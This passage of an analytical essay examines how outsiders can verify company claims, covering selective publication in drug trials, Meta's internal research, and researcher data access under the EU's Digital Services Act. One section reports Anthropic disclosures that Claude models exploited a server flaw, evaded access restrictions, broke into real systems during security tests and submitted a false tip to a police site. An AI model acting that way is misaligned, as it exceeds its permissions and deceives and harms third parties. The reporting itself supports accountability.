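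A company may keep a result private even when everyone knows that it has one. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling also stops early if publishing harms the company, for example by helping competitors. On the same scale of 0 to 100, if that harm is equivalent to 10 points, the company will hide any result below 20.

The theory also assumes that audiences are suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which one player decided whether to reveal a number to another, who then had to guess it. Players with low numbers tended to hide them, and the guessers overestimated hidden numbers. Newspaper readers are probably even less suspicious, because they often don't know that a figure is missing.

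Outside reviewers can start with questions a company can answer without revealing embarrassing results, such as whether it ran an experiment on a feature, which outcomes it recorded and when the experiment finished. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose similar questions about the models that AI companies use for their own research. They would ask how a developer has tested whether a model can fool its monitors, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They concede that the answers could expose trade secrets or attract regulators' attention, and suggest giving the public a summary and trusted outsiders the details. They also want developers to report benchmark scores with each major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A fixed timetable prevents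 a company from waiting for good results before it reports.

A company that expects questions of this kind has a reason not to measure, and only a duty to measure can fix this problem.

### Antidepressant trials and the regulator's files

The best evidence on how far selective publication can distort the record comes from medicine, because a regulator has a nearly complete list of studies. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials it will use to support its application, and submit the results whether or not it publishes them.

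Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the FDA, and his colleagues used these files in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They searched the journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and the companies had published 37 of those. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner's team thought conveyed a positive result, and three were published as negative. Doctors who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged 51% positive.

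Selective publication also inflated the apparent size of the benefit. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. In response, Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, asked whether more than a thousand randomised trials had produced an "evidence myth". Turner's data don't support a conclusion that strong, since each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo once the unpublished trials were included. The journals had exaggerated a modest effect that was probably real. But Ioannidis is right about quantity, because hundreds of positive articles don't make a finding reliable if they were all subject to the same selective publication.

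The problem has since shrunk. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), using 30 trials of four newer antidepressants with 13,747 patients. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Among the negative trials, the share whose published conclusions agreed with the FDA's rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. The estimated benefit of the newer drugs was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, so the exaggeration had halved from 0.10 to 0.05.

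Between the approvals of the two groups of drugs, leading medical journals began to refuse trials that their sponsors had not registered in advance, and Congress required companies to post many results online. These rules may well have caused the improvement, but four drugs are too few to be sure. Turner and colleagues also studied only whether the drugs worked, not how completely companies reported side effects. They relied on the FDA's reading of each trial, while other researchers have reanalysed the patient records from individual trials.

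Outsiders can't identify unpublished experiments without a list of all the experiments that were run. Technology companies run live experiments all the time, and no public authority keeps a general register of them. If a platform ran 74 experiments on a safety feature and published 51, nobody outside the company could count the 23 it left out.

### Whether the funder changes the result

Turner's team compared what companies knew with what they published. Other researchers have compared the results of studies that companies pay for with those of independent studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that did this for drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results, so if half of independent studies reported them, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored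 studies were also 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly. Sponsored trials were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. These checks therefore don't explain why the sponsored trials' results were more favourable.

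Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases drug studies. Defenders of industry research can reasonably reply that companies pay for large, expensive trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, so more of those trials should succeed. Companies may also test something different from what academics test, such as whether a drug beats placebo instead of whether it beats the best alternative. A difference in averages between two groups of studies can't exclude either explanation.

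Trials that compare two drugs directly make the first explanation harder to believe. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotics. In 90% of the 33 trials sponsored by a manufacturer, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug, but the companies can't all have had the better drug. Tamar Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same combination of drugs but had different funders. A drug looked considerably more effective when its maker had funded the trial. The design of the trials and the patients in them explained little of the gap, but unpublished results could explain much of it.

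The reply about different questions is stronger, but it doesn't help the companies much, because the sponsor usually chose the question. A trial that gives the rival drug at too low a dose can be honest in every other way. The first thing to check in a technology company's claim is therefore the comparison, such as OpenAI's choice of GPT-4o as the baseline for its clinicians' ratings.

Knowing who paid for a study is a reason to examine it more closely, but it doesn't show whether the study is flawed or how.

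### Industry ties in research on social media and AI

Research on technology has nothing as good as the antidepressant studies, but researchers have started to count the financial ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) examined articles on social media in leading scientific journals. About half had authors with ties to the industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and the articles did not disclose most of these ties. Undisclosed ties were also common among the editors and reviewers who handled the papers. Research with industry ties was less likely to study the effects of platform-wide features.

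That last finding fits evidence from medicine suggesting that money affects which questions researchers study. But it is a correlation, and companies may prefer to work with academics who already study individual users. The study also didn't test whether papers with industry ties report more favourable results. To test that, researchers would need pairs of studies of the same question, one with industry involvement and one without, and such pairs are rare when only the company has the data.

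*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Max Martin Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry-funded share of papers at ten top AI conferences rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. These papers were also more likely to be highly cited. This is evidence of influence over what the field reads, but it is little evidence about whether the papers are right. These companies own much of the field's best equipment, so their papers might attract attention for good reasons.

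### Meta's internal research

No register of company experiments exists, so outsiders mostly learn about unpublished ones through lawsuits and leaks. In November 2025, a court filing by US school districts described Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to the internal documents, those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

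The school districts allege that Meta then halted the work and dismissed the result as a product of negative media coverage, while one of its researchers insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble how tobacco companies treated their research on cigarettes. The filing also alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

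Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, answered that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025), he explained that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after giving it up. The objection is serious because people who quit Facebook know they have quit, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. A drug trial can use a placebo to keep patients from knowing which treatment they received.

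But the objection applies equally to published experiments. In the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis of 32 randomised trials, with 5,544 participants in total, in which people cut down on social media. Depression fell by an average of 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. Meta's unpublished result points in the same direction as this public evidence and has the same main weakness, so it probably adds little to what scientists know today about social media. It matters more as evidence of how the company treated an unwelcome result, because a flawed method is usually a reason to run a better study. Meta's explanation could be tested by checking whether the company has relied on studies with the same flaw when their results were favourable.

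Documents from lawsuits also have a selection problem, but in the opposite direction. The school districts' lawyers chose which sentences to quote, and Meta accuses them of cherry-picking. The quoted sentence about Mercury gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. When the filing appeared, the underlying documents were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone said that Meta objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. Haidt and Rausch's website collects dozens of Meta's internal research projects, but these came out through whistleblowers and lawyers, so they can't show what a typical internal study found. A complete list of Meta's studies would help whichever side is right.

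Information can also go missing before it reaches the people who speak for a company. At the August 2026 trial, the states showed jurors a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting important information on teenagers' safety from material for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. MLex reports that Mosseri defended Meta's commitment to transparency. If the complaint was accurate, an executive could sincerely say something in public that the company's own research contradicted. An outsider should therefore ask for the original study as well as the summary managers saw.

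Courts can compare a company's public statements with its internal records, which few researchers can do. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury considered 29 public claims by Facebook and its executives about privacy and content moderation. According to *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026), the jurors found 26 of them willfully deceptive, including nine about the company's response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from tens of millions of profiles. Hendrix includes statements on hate speech, violence and misinformation among those that misled the public, but *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that the state failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. Meta disagrees with the verdict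 and says that the state is distorting its record.

In its defence, Facebook argued that it removes 99% of the content that violates its standards. But percentages this high in Meta's regular reports have usually meant that the company found 99% of the content it acted on before any user complained. That calculation excludes posts that nobody found. In internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen made public in 2021, Facebook staff estimated that the company acted on as little as 3–5% of hate speech. The company's reports left out this estimate, which can be right even if the 99% figure is too, because they measure different things.

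### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Companies can also influence research before it produces results. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he reportedly wrote that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team.

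OpenAI says it has only widened the scope of the team's work, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The two accounts can both be true. A team with a wider remit may spend less time on job losses without anyone forbidding the subject, and a manager who wants solutions alongside problems may seem reasonable to one employee and like a censor to another.

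The dispute is about economic research, but the same pressures could affect research on safety. Outsiders can't settle the dispute by reading what OpenAI has published, because an absence of gloomy papers could mean that the company blocked them, that the economists never wrote them or that the findings weren't gloomy. Outsiders would need to know which projects the team proposed, which it finished and who decided what happened to each. A company that wants to avoid such accusations could let researchers register a study before they see the data, and could promise to publish the result whatever it is.

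### Late detection and late reporting

A company that reports an incident late may have been hiding it or may not have known about it. The two problems have different remedies, and a recent case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes it possible to tell them apart.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, such as exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and working around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It didn't name the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

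In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached detectives, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

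Claude sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic notified the police on October 7 and told them that it had discovered this on September 28. So it took Anthropic 72 days to notice the incident and nine more to report it. A strict reporting deadline would have saved at most nine days, while closer monitoring of the model could have saved the other 72. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the date of discovery, although it should be possible to confirm it from the company's internal logs.

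Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found their own record of the submission among the site's stored tips after Anthropic contacted them, and could confirm that nobody had acted on it. The other organisations remain unnamed, so outsiders can't ask them whether the impact on their systems was minimal too.

Companies also leave out incidents that their searches miss. On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff came across them while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated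 scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic missed another break-in, though it relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of Claude models. The statement also covered only incidents of "similar or worse severity", not lesser ones. Anthropic discovered the false police tip 19 days after publishing that statement, and considers the behaviours in its October report significantly less severe than the break-ins, so the two reports don't conflict. But someone who read only the first could easily have concluded that nothing else had happened. To assess a company's report that it found no other cases, an outsider needs to know which records it searched, how it searched them and how serious a case had to be to count.

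## Requesting data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Leaks and lawsuits only occasionally reveal a company's internal research. In the EU, researchers can also apply for it. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives them rights to data held by very large platforms and search engines. These services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission has designated them for the law's strictest duties. There are about 25 of them, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that ChatGPT recently joined the list as a search engine.

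### Two rights of access

Article 40(12) covers data that the public can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers request it directly from the platform. Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see. To get it, researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the DSA. If the coordinator approves them, they become "vetted researchers" for that one project, and the coordinator sends the platform a formal demand for the data, called a reasoned request.

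More people and organisations have the right to public data, including nonprofits that are not research institutions. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need. The law's text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires platforms to give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

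Researchers may use public data under Article 40(12) only to detect, identify and understand systemic risks in the EU. Article 40(4) also lets them assess whether a platform's measures against those risks are adequate and what effects they have. A claim that a safety feature works is about such a measure, so 40(4) is the better route for checking it.

Article 34 lists four groups of systemic risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the DSA, requires each very large platform to assess these risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical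 impact on them. Article 35 requires platforms to take measures to reduce the risks.

Researchers can request the kinds of data that many safety claims leave out. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure for Article 40(4), lists examples such as records of what individual users saw, information about moderation systems and changes to them, and the results of A/B tests, the live experiments platforms run on new features. An applicant could therefore ask Meta for the results of every experiment it ran on one of Instagram's safety tools in a given year, including unpublished results. A researcher studying why the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose could ask for the sampled views, their labels and a log of changes to the reviewers' instructions. The coordinator would still have to agree that the project needs all the data requested.

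Research under Article 40(4) has to concern systemic risks in the EU, so the provision is little help with a claim about American teenagers alone. It also doesn't apply to robotaxi operators. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* raises the question of how coordinators will interpret "systemic risk", since an application depends entirely on that interpretation.

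### Applying for non-public data

The Commission's regulation is a delegated act, meaning that the DSA left it to the Commission to work out the details. It took effect on October 29, 2025, more than three years after the DSA became law. Applicants have to meet seven conditions, which come from the DSA:

1. Every researcher belongs to a research organisation.
2. The researchers are independent of commercial interests.
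3. The application discloses the project's funding.
4. The researchers can keep the data secure and confidential, and protect personal data.
5. The project needs the data for the periods requested, and the request is proportionate.
6. The project studies systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them.
7. The researchers will publish their results free of charge within a reasonable time.

Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most applications. The regulator's *Article 40 DSA*, a list of answers for applicants, explains that a civil society group can count as a research organisation if it does scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. Journalists and independent researchers need an affiliation with a research organisation. Researchers don't have to be based in the EU.

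The regulator also warns that disclosing a commercial interest is not enough. Applicants must show that they are independent of such interests, and the delegated act calls for each of them to declare interests relevant to the project. This is stricter than the practice of academic journals, which usually only ask authors to disclose their ties.

The Irish regulator expects applicants to find out first whether public data would be enough. The next step is to read the platform's data catalogue, which the delegated act requires each platform to publish. The catalogue must describe data the platform holds and suggest how researchers could safely use them. It doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can request data it leaves out.

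That freedom is necessary because the catalogues are poor. In a keynote reported in Bruns's post, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described them as underdeveloped and highly superficial. Weller advised researchers to think about what data a platform must hold beyond what its existing research tools offer. A company's own claims can help them work this out. If a platform publishes a prevalence estimate, it must have drawn and labelled a sample, so an applicant can ask for the sample and the labels with some confidence that they exist.

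Researchers apply through the Commission's online portal. They need a separate application for each platform, even for the same project. In each application, they describe the data, explain why the project needs them, and set out the privacy and security risks and how they will handle those risks. Researchers who want personal data also have to give a legal basis under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and may have to carry out a formal assessment of the risks to the people concerned.

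A team can apply either to the coordinator in the country where its research organisation is based or directly to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base. The first coordinator gives an initial opinion and forwards the application to the second, which makes the decision in both cases. Coimisiún na Meán expects a large number of applications, so its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to start with their own national coordinator.

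The deciding coordinator has 80 working days from submission to issue a reasoned request or explain why it can't. It can take longer in justified cases if it tells the applicants why and gives them a new date. The delegated act sets no maximum for the delay. The coordinator may consult independent experts and data protection authorities.

A reasoned request specifies the data, when access must begin and end, and how the platform must provide the data. The coordinator publishes an overview of each request on the portal. Later applicants could use these overviews to point to data that a platform has already had to provide.

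### When the platform objects

A platform has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend a reasoned request. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data, or that providing the data would cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

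When a platform objects on grounds of security or secrecy, the coordinator considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. According to the preamble of the delegated act, commercial concerns are a reason to change the means of access, for example by adding security requirements. They don't automatically justify refusal. So a platform that is worried about its trade secrets can ask that researchers work on its computers, but it can't withhold the data just because competitors would like to see them.

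The other objection could cause more trouble for people checking safety claims. If a platform has never measured how many harmful posts its classifier misses, it can truthfully answer that the figure doesn't exist, and the delegated act gives non-existence as an example of a justified reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for the records they need to measure the error rate themselves, such as a random sample of posts with the classifier's decision on each.

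If the platform disagrees with the coordinator's decision on the amendment, it can request mediation, which it must pay for. The coordinator may decline to take part and is not bound by the mediation. If the two sides fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, can be extended |
| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days |
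| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days at most |

If every step takes the maximum time allowed and the data aren't released until mediation ends, the process lasts 145 working days plus 30 calendar days. This comes to 233 days, or more than seven months, not counting public holidays and extensions. By then the company may have replaced the feature it made a claim about. Applicants should ask for records from the period the claim covers, and apply before the platform deletes them.

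A platform can also go to court at any time during the mediation. Lawyers at the Irish firm Matheson write on Mondaq that a platform may have to challenge the reasoned request itself if it believes a researcher is entitled to no data. It would use the appeal routes in Ireland's Broadcasting Act, which have tight deadlines. The DSA's time limits don't cover such a challenge, so a determined company could delay a request for much longer than seven months.

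### Working with the data

The coordinator decides how researchers get access. The platform may send them files if the data is less sensitive. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a computer system where researchers can analyse data but can't copy it out. Either the platform or a third party can run this environment. The operator must give each researcher a personal login, keep records of who accessed the system and provide enough computing power for the project.

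When the platform is the operator, the company being examined runs the system that researchers use to examine it. It might see from its logs which comparisons they are trying, and it could prepare a reply before they publish. Applicants can suggest a third-party operator for this reason, but the coordinator makes the final decision.

The delegated act also requires platforms to supply the documentation needed to understand the data, such as logs of changes and codebooks explaining what each field means. Researchers could use the logs to find out, for example, that a company redefined "harmful" halfway through the period it reported on. Platforms can't forbid standard analytical software or force researchers to delete data early, unless the reasoned request includes those restrictions.

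Vetted researchers must publish their results, but they can't share the data with anyone outside the approved team, including journal reviewers. They must also submit a new application to add a team member, extend the access period or use the same data for another project. These restrictions protect users' privacy, but a second team that doubts the result has to go through the whole procedure to reanalyse the data. Until it gets access, the platform may be the only other party able to check the work.

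If the coordinator finds that a researcher no longer meets the conditions for access, it must end the access after hearing the researcher's side. It can investigate based on information from third parties, and Article 40 does not prevent the platform from supplying that information.

### The first applications

Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, transparency in advertising and AI features. Matheson's lawyers, writing around June, still expected the first Irish reasoned request soon.

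The 80-working-day deadline for the last of those 49 applications fell around September 8, or slightly later with public holidays. According to Bruns's September 16 notes on Weller's keynote, coordinators had not yet approved any application under Article 40(4). So for each of the 49 that had not been withdrawn, coordinators had by then refused the application, extended the deadline or missed it.

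As of mid-September, no researcher had used Article 40(4) to check a platform's claim. Nobody knew how platforms would respond to a reasoned request, because the coordinators had not sent any on behalf of vetted researchers. It was too early to call the procedure a failure, since it had existed for less than 11 months and some of the first applications were probably weak.

#### A refused request for TikTok data

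The best account of a refusal is *If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, two of the applicants. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, asked TikTok for data to study the 2024 Romanian presidential election. Hidden influencer marketing and political livestreams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage in that election.

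They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool didn't reliably deliver, and for non-public data such as posts users reported, shares outside the app and the internal guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules. The delegated act allows applicants to request data available elsewhere if they justify the request, for example by showing that the other source is unreliable.

The team filed its application with the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator, which decides on requests to TikTok, refused the application on February 19, 2026. It found that the application failed five of the seven conditions: affiliation, independence, data security, the need for the data and periods requested, and the plan for publishing results without exposing personal data. By elimination, the application met the conditions on funding disclosure and research purpose.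 The regulator therefore seems to have accepted the subject as a systemic risk and objected to how the team had documented its case.

The failure on affiliation shows how formal the process is. All three researchers worked full time at universities, but they submitted their proof in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the Irish regulator accepts. The team had also applied without the regulator's guidance for applicants, which sets out its expectations on data protection, security and proportionality. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported a day after the refusal that the regulator had published this guidance.

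Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had treated the application like one for a research grant, which other academics mostly judge. In an Article 40 application, researchers ask a public authority for a legal order that a company can challenge in court, so the authority needs proof of things that a grant committee would assume. They had also assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply because they had applied in the Netherlands, but the Dutch opinion wasn't binding and Irish law governed the procedure.

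They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and information security staff from the start, and to treat the application as the institution's own. A team from several universities may need contracts that settle who is liable if data leak. They also ask researchers to wait until they are ready to apply, since a weak application takes up the time of an authority with limited staff. Translating an employment contract is cheap, but small universities and nonprofits will find it harder to pay for the legal and security work, which is expensive.

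They don't object to the high standard, because the data can expose serious weaknesses in European society. But they question whether ordinary academic publishing suits findings that reviewers can't check against the data, and suggest that researchers may need new forms of peer review.

One refusal, described by the applicants who received it, can't show how coordinators treat applications in general. It does suggest that many early refusals may reflect applicants' paperwork more than the merits of their research.

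#### AlgorithmWatch and Google's AI Overviews

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Berlin, also applied in the first week. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google after reading AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above the search results. If readers stop visiting news sites, the sites lose income, and AlgorithmWatch considers this a systemic risk to media pluralism.

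AlgorithmWatch sent the request to the German coordinator, according to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* It had tried once before, on February 17, 2024, with a request about chatbots and the European Parliament elections. The right to request data was supposed to take effect that day but couldn't be used for another 20 months, well after the elections.

AlgorithmWatch requested internal data from Google, but coordinators had approved no applications by September 16, 2026, so it had no access under Article 40(4) by then. In its press release, AlgorithmWatch called itself one of the first organisations to use the new rules "to gain access to internal data", although according to the same release it was only requesting the data. Google's EU base is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator decides and the German coordinator can only give an opinion.

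The case also shows why internal data would help. Researchers can use test searches to prove that an AI Overview appeared, but not to find out how often ordinary users see one. Google said it wouldn't show AI Overviews for news or political topics. When AlgorithmWatch searched for information about the German government in September 2025, it easily got them, and several still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor. Such summaries appeared less often in later searches, but AlgorithmWatch couldn't tell whether Google had reacted to a complaint or changed the product for another reason.

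The requested traffic figures would not show how much traffic AI summaries take away from websites, because people who get a summary may be asking simpler questions and might have visited fewer websites anyway. Google could measure the effect by running an experiment that withheld summaries from a random group of users. The delegated act lists such experiments among the data that researchers can request.

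### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms benefit from this gap because they can define the term narrowly. Annabell compared the legal texts, the platforms' published catalogues and ten responses to the Commission's 2024 consultation, which covered 15 of the 25 very large services at the time.

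Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should mean only raw, quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. If coordinators accepted both positions, researchers would get almost nothing. Meta argued that platforms shouldn't have to create new data, for instance by building tools to record things they don't yet record. This is the most reasonable of the objections, since such work can be expensive and the law also accepts that a platform can't hand over data it doesn't have. But a platform that extracts existing records from its own systems is hardly "creating" data.

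The catalogues, which platforms began to publish in November 2025, vary just as widely. Meta and Google link to existing datasets and research tools. TikTok, Amazon and Temu provide tables of mostly numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando has the broadest catalogue, which includes A/B tests and documents on moderation. This weakens any argument that such material is too sensitive even to list.

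A narrow definition of data would be a particular problem for checking safety claims, because it could exclude the labelling guide behind a published figure. Platforms have to provide codebooks with any data they release, and these may include the guide. The delegated act's examples also go well beyond tables of numbers, so a coordinator has good grounds to reject the narrow definition.

Platforms have also objected on grounds of privacy and secrecy. Weller recounted that they had called their data highly sensitive and said researchers were likely to be careless with it, although the same companies regularly sell data to paying customers. The privacy concern is real for some 40(4) requests, such as those for a person's full viewing history, which advertisers cannot simply buy. It is much weaker for counts, experiment results and moderation rules, which do not identify anyone. In *Seeing in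 the dark*, Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) argue for reading the access rules broadly, so that researchers can study how a platform works as a system despite such objections.

### Public data and the case against X

Researchers have used the right to public data for longer, with mixed results. In disclosures under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, TikTok reported accepting 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025. YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. X has turned down about three quarters of its applicants.

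The platforms calculate their own acceptance rates, and the result depends on whether they count incomplete or withdrawn applications. A rise could mean that a platform became more lenient or that applicants learned what it required. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) notes that platforms often have little incentive to share data, especially when the findings may make them look bad. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory's *DSA40 Data Access Tracker* provides a check on the platforms' numbers by collecting researchers' reports of their applications, but researchers with a grievance may be more likely to fill in its form.

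A platform's approval is also of little use to applicants if the data it provides are poor. Democracy Reporting International's *Overview of Platform Data Access Mechanisms (2025)* compares seven companies and services on who may apply, how they vet applicants, how access works and what data are available.

The Commission can act against a platform that denies access. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok. AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach. However, the Commission looks for systematic violations and doesn't give opinions on individual applications.

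The European Commission issued its first non-compliance decision under the Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million, of which €40 million was for failures on researchers' access to public data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) lists four failures: X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited the amount of data and the length of access, and prohibited researchers by contract from collecting data themselves.

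The decision affects other platforms because it interprets the law. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that platforms may not use prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of their affiliation or location, or use contracts to ban scraping, which is using software to collect what a website displays. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk". That should help applicants under 40(4) as well, although coordinators will decide those cases.

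In mid-July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the failures. X promised to screen applications properly, process them much faster, provide data free of charge and change its terms so that they no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make these changes, and an independent auditor will check the result.

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had called the plan "overall inadequate to address the infringement". The Commission accepted it only after clarifying key requirements for carrying it out. Bekavac and Palmieri mainly object that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining "appropriate", and that it could still use technical barriers to block scraping that its contract no longer forbids. They also worry that the auditor will check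 only whether X has an application form and a fee waiver. They want the auditor to compare the data X supplies with the posts users see, as they did for other platforms in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026).

Researchers can also sue for access, as Democracy Reporting International did when it took X to court in Berlin over public data about elections. By March 2026, researchers had won a legal dispute over access to X's data under the DSA. Lawsuits matter because the Commission doesn't rule on individual applications, and an election study can lose much of its value during a general investigation. The Commission published its preliminary findings on X in July 2024 and took another 17 months to reach a decision. But few research teams can afford to sue a large company each time they need data.

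Researchers and platforms also disagree over what "publicly accessible" means. The DSA does not define the term, and Bekavac and Palmieri report that Meta has changed its definition three times since launching its research tool. Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) reads Article 40(12) as a right to collect or scrape the information platforms display to users. Bekavac and Palmieri would likewise include everything a platform recommends to users, along with the technical information it sends to their devices.

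Platforms object that a broad definition would threaten privacy. Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X sold equivalent access for $5,000 a month, so the data can hardly be too sensitive for researchers who meet the law's security conditions. This is a strong reply to X's claims of confidentiality but a weaker one to concerns about users' privacy, since someone with 50 followers may not expect a university to store their posts, whether or not X also sells them. Meta and TikTok set minimum follower counts partly for this reason, but these minimums also exclude many posts that the platforms themselves recommend to strangers. Bekavac and Palmieri prefer to keep those posts in scope and protect the people who wrote them through rules on how researchers store and publish data. Their approach is better for checking claims about what users see, because a dataset without small accounts omits some of the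 posts those claims cover.

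## Which AI products and claims the law opens to outsiders

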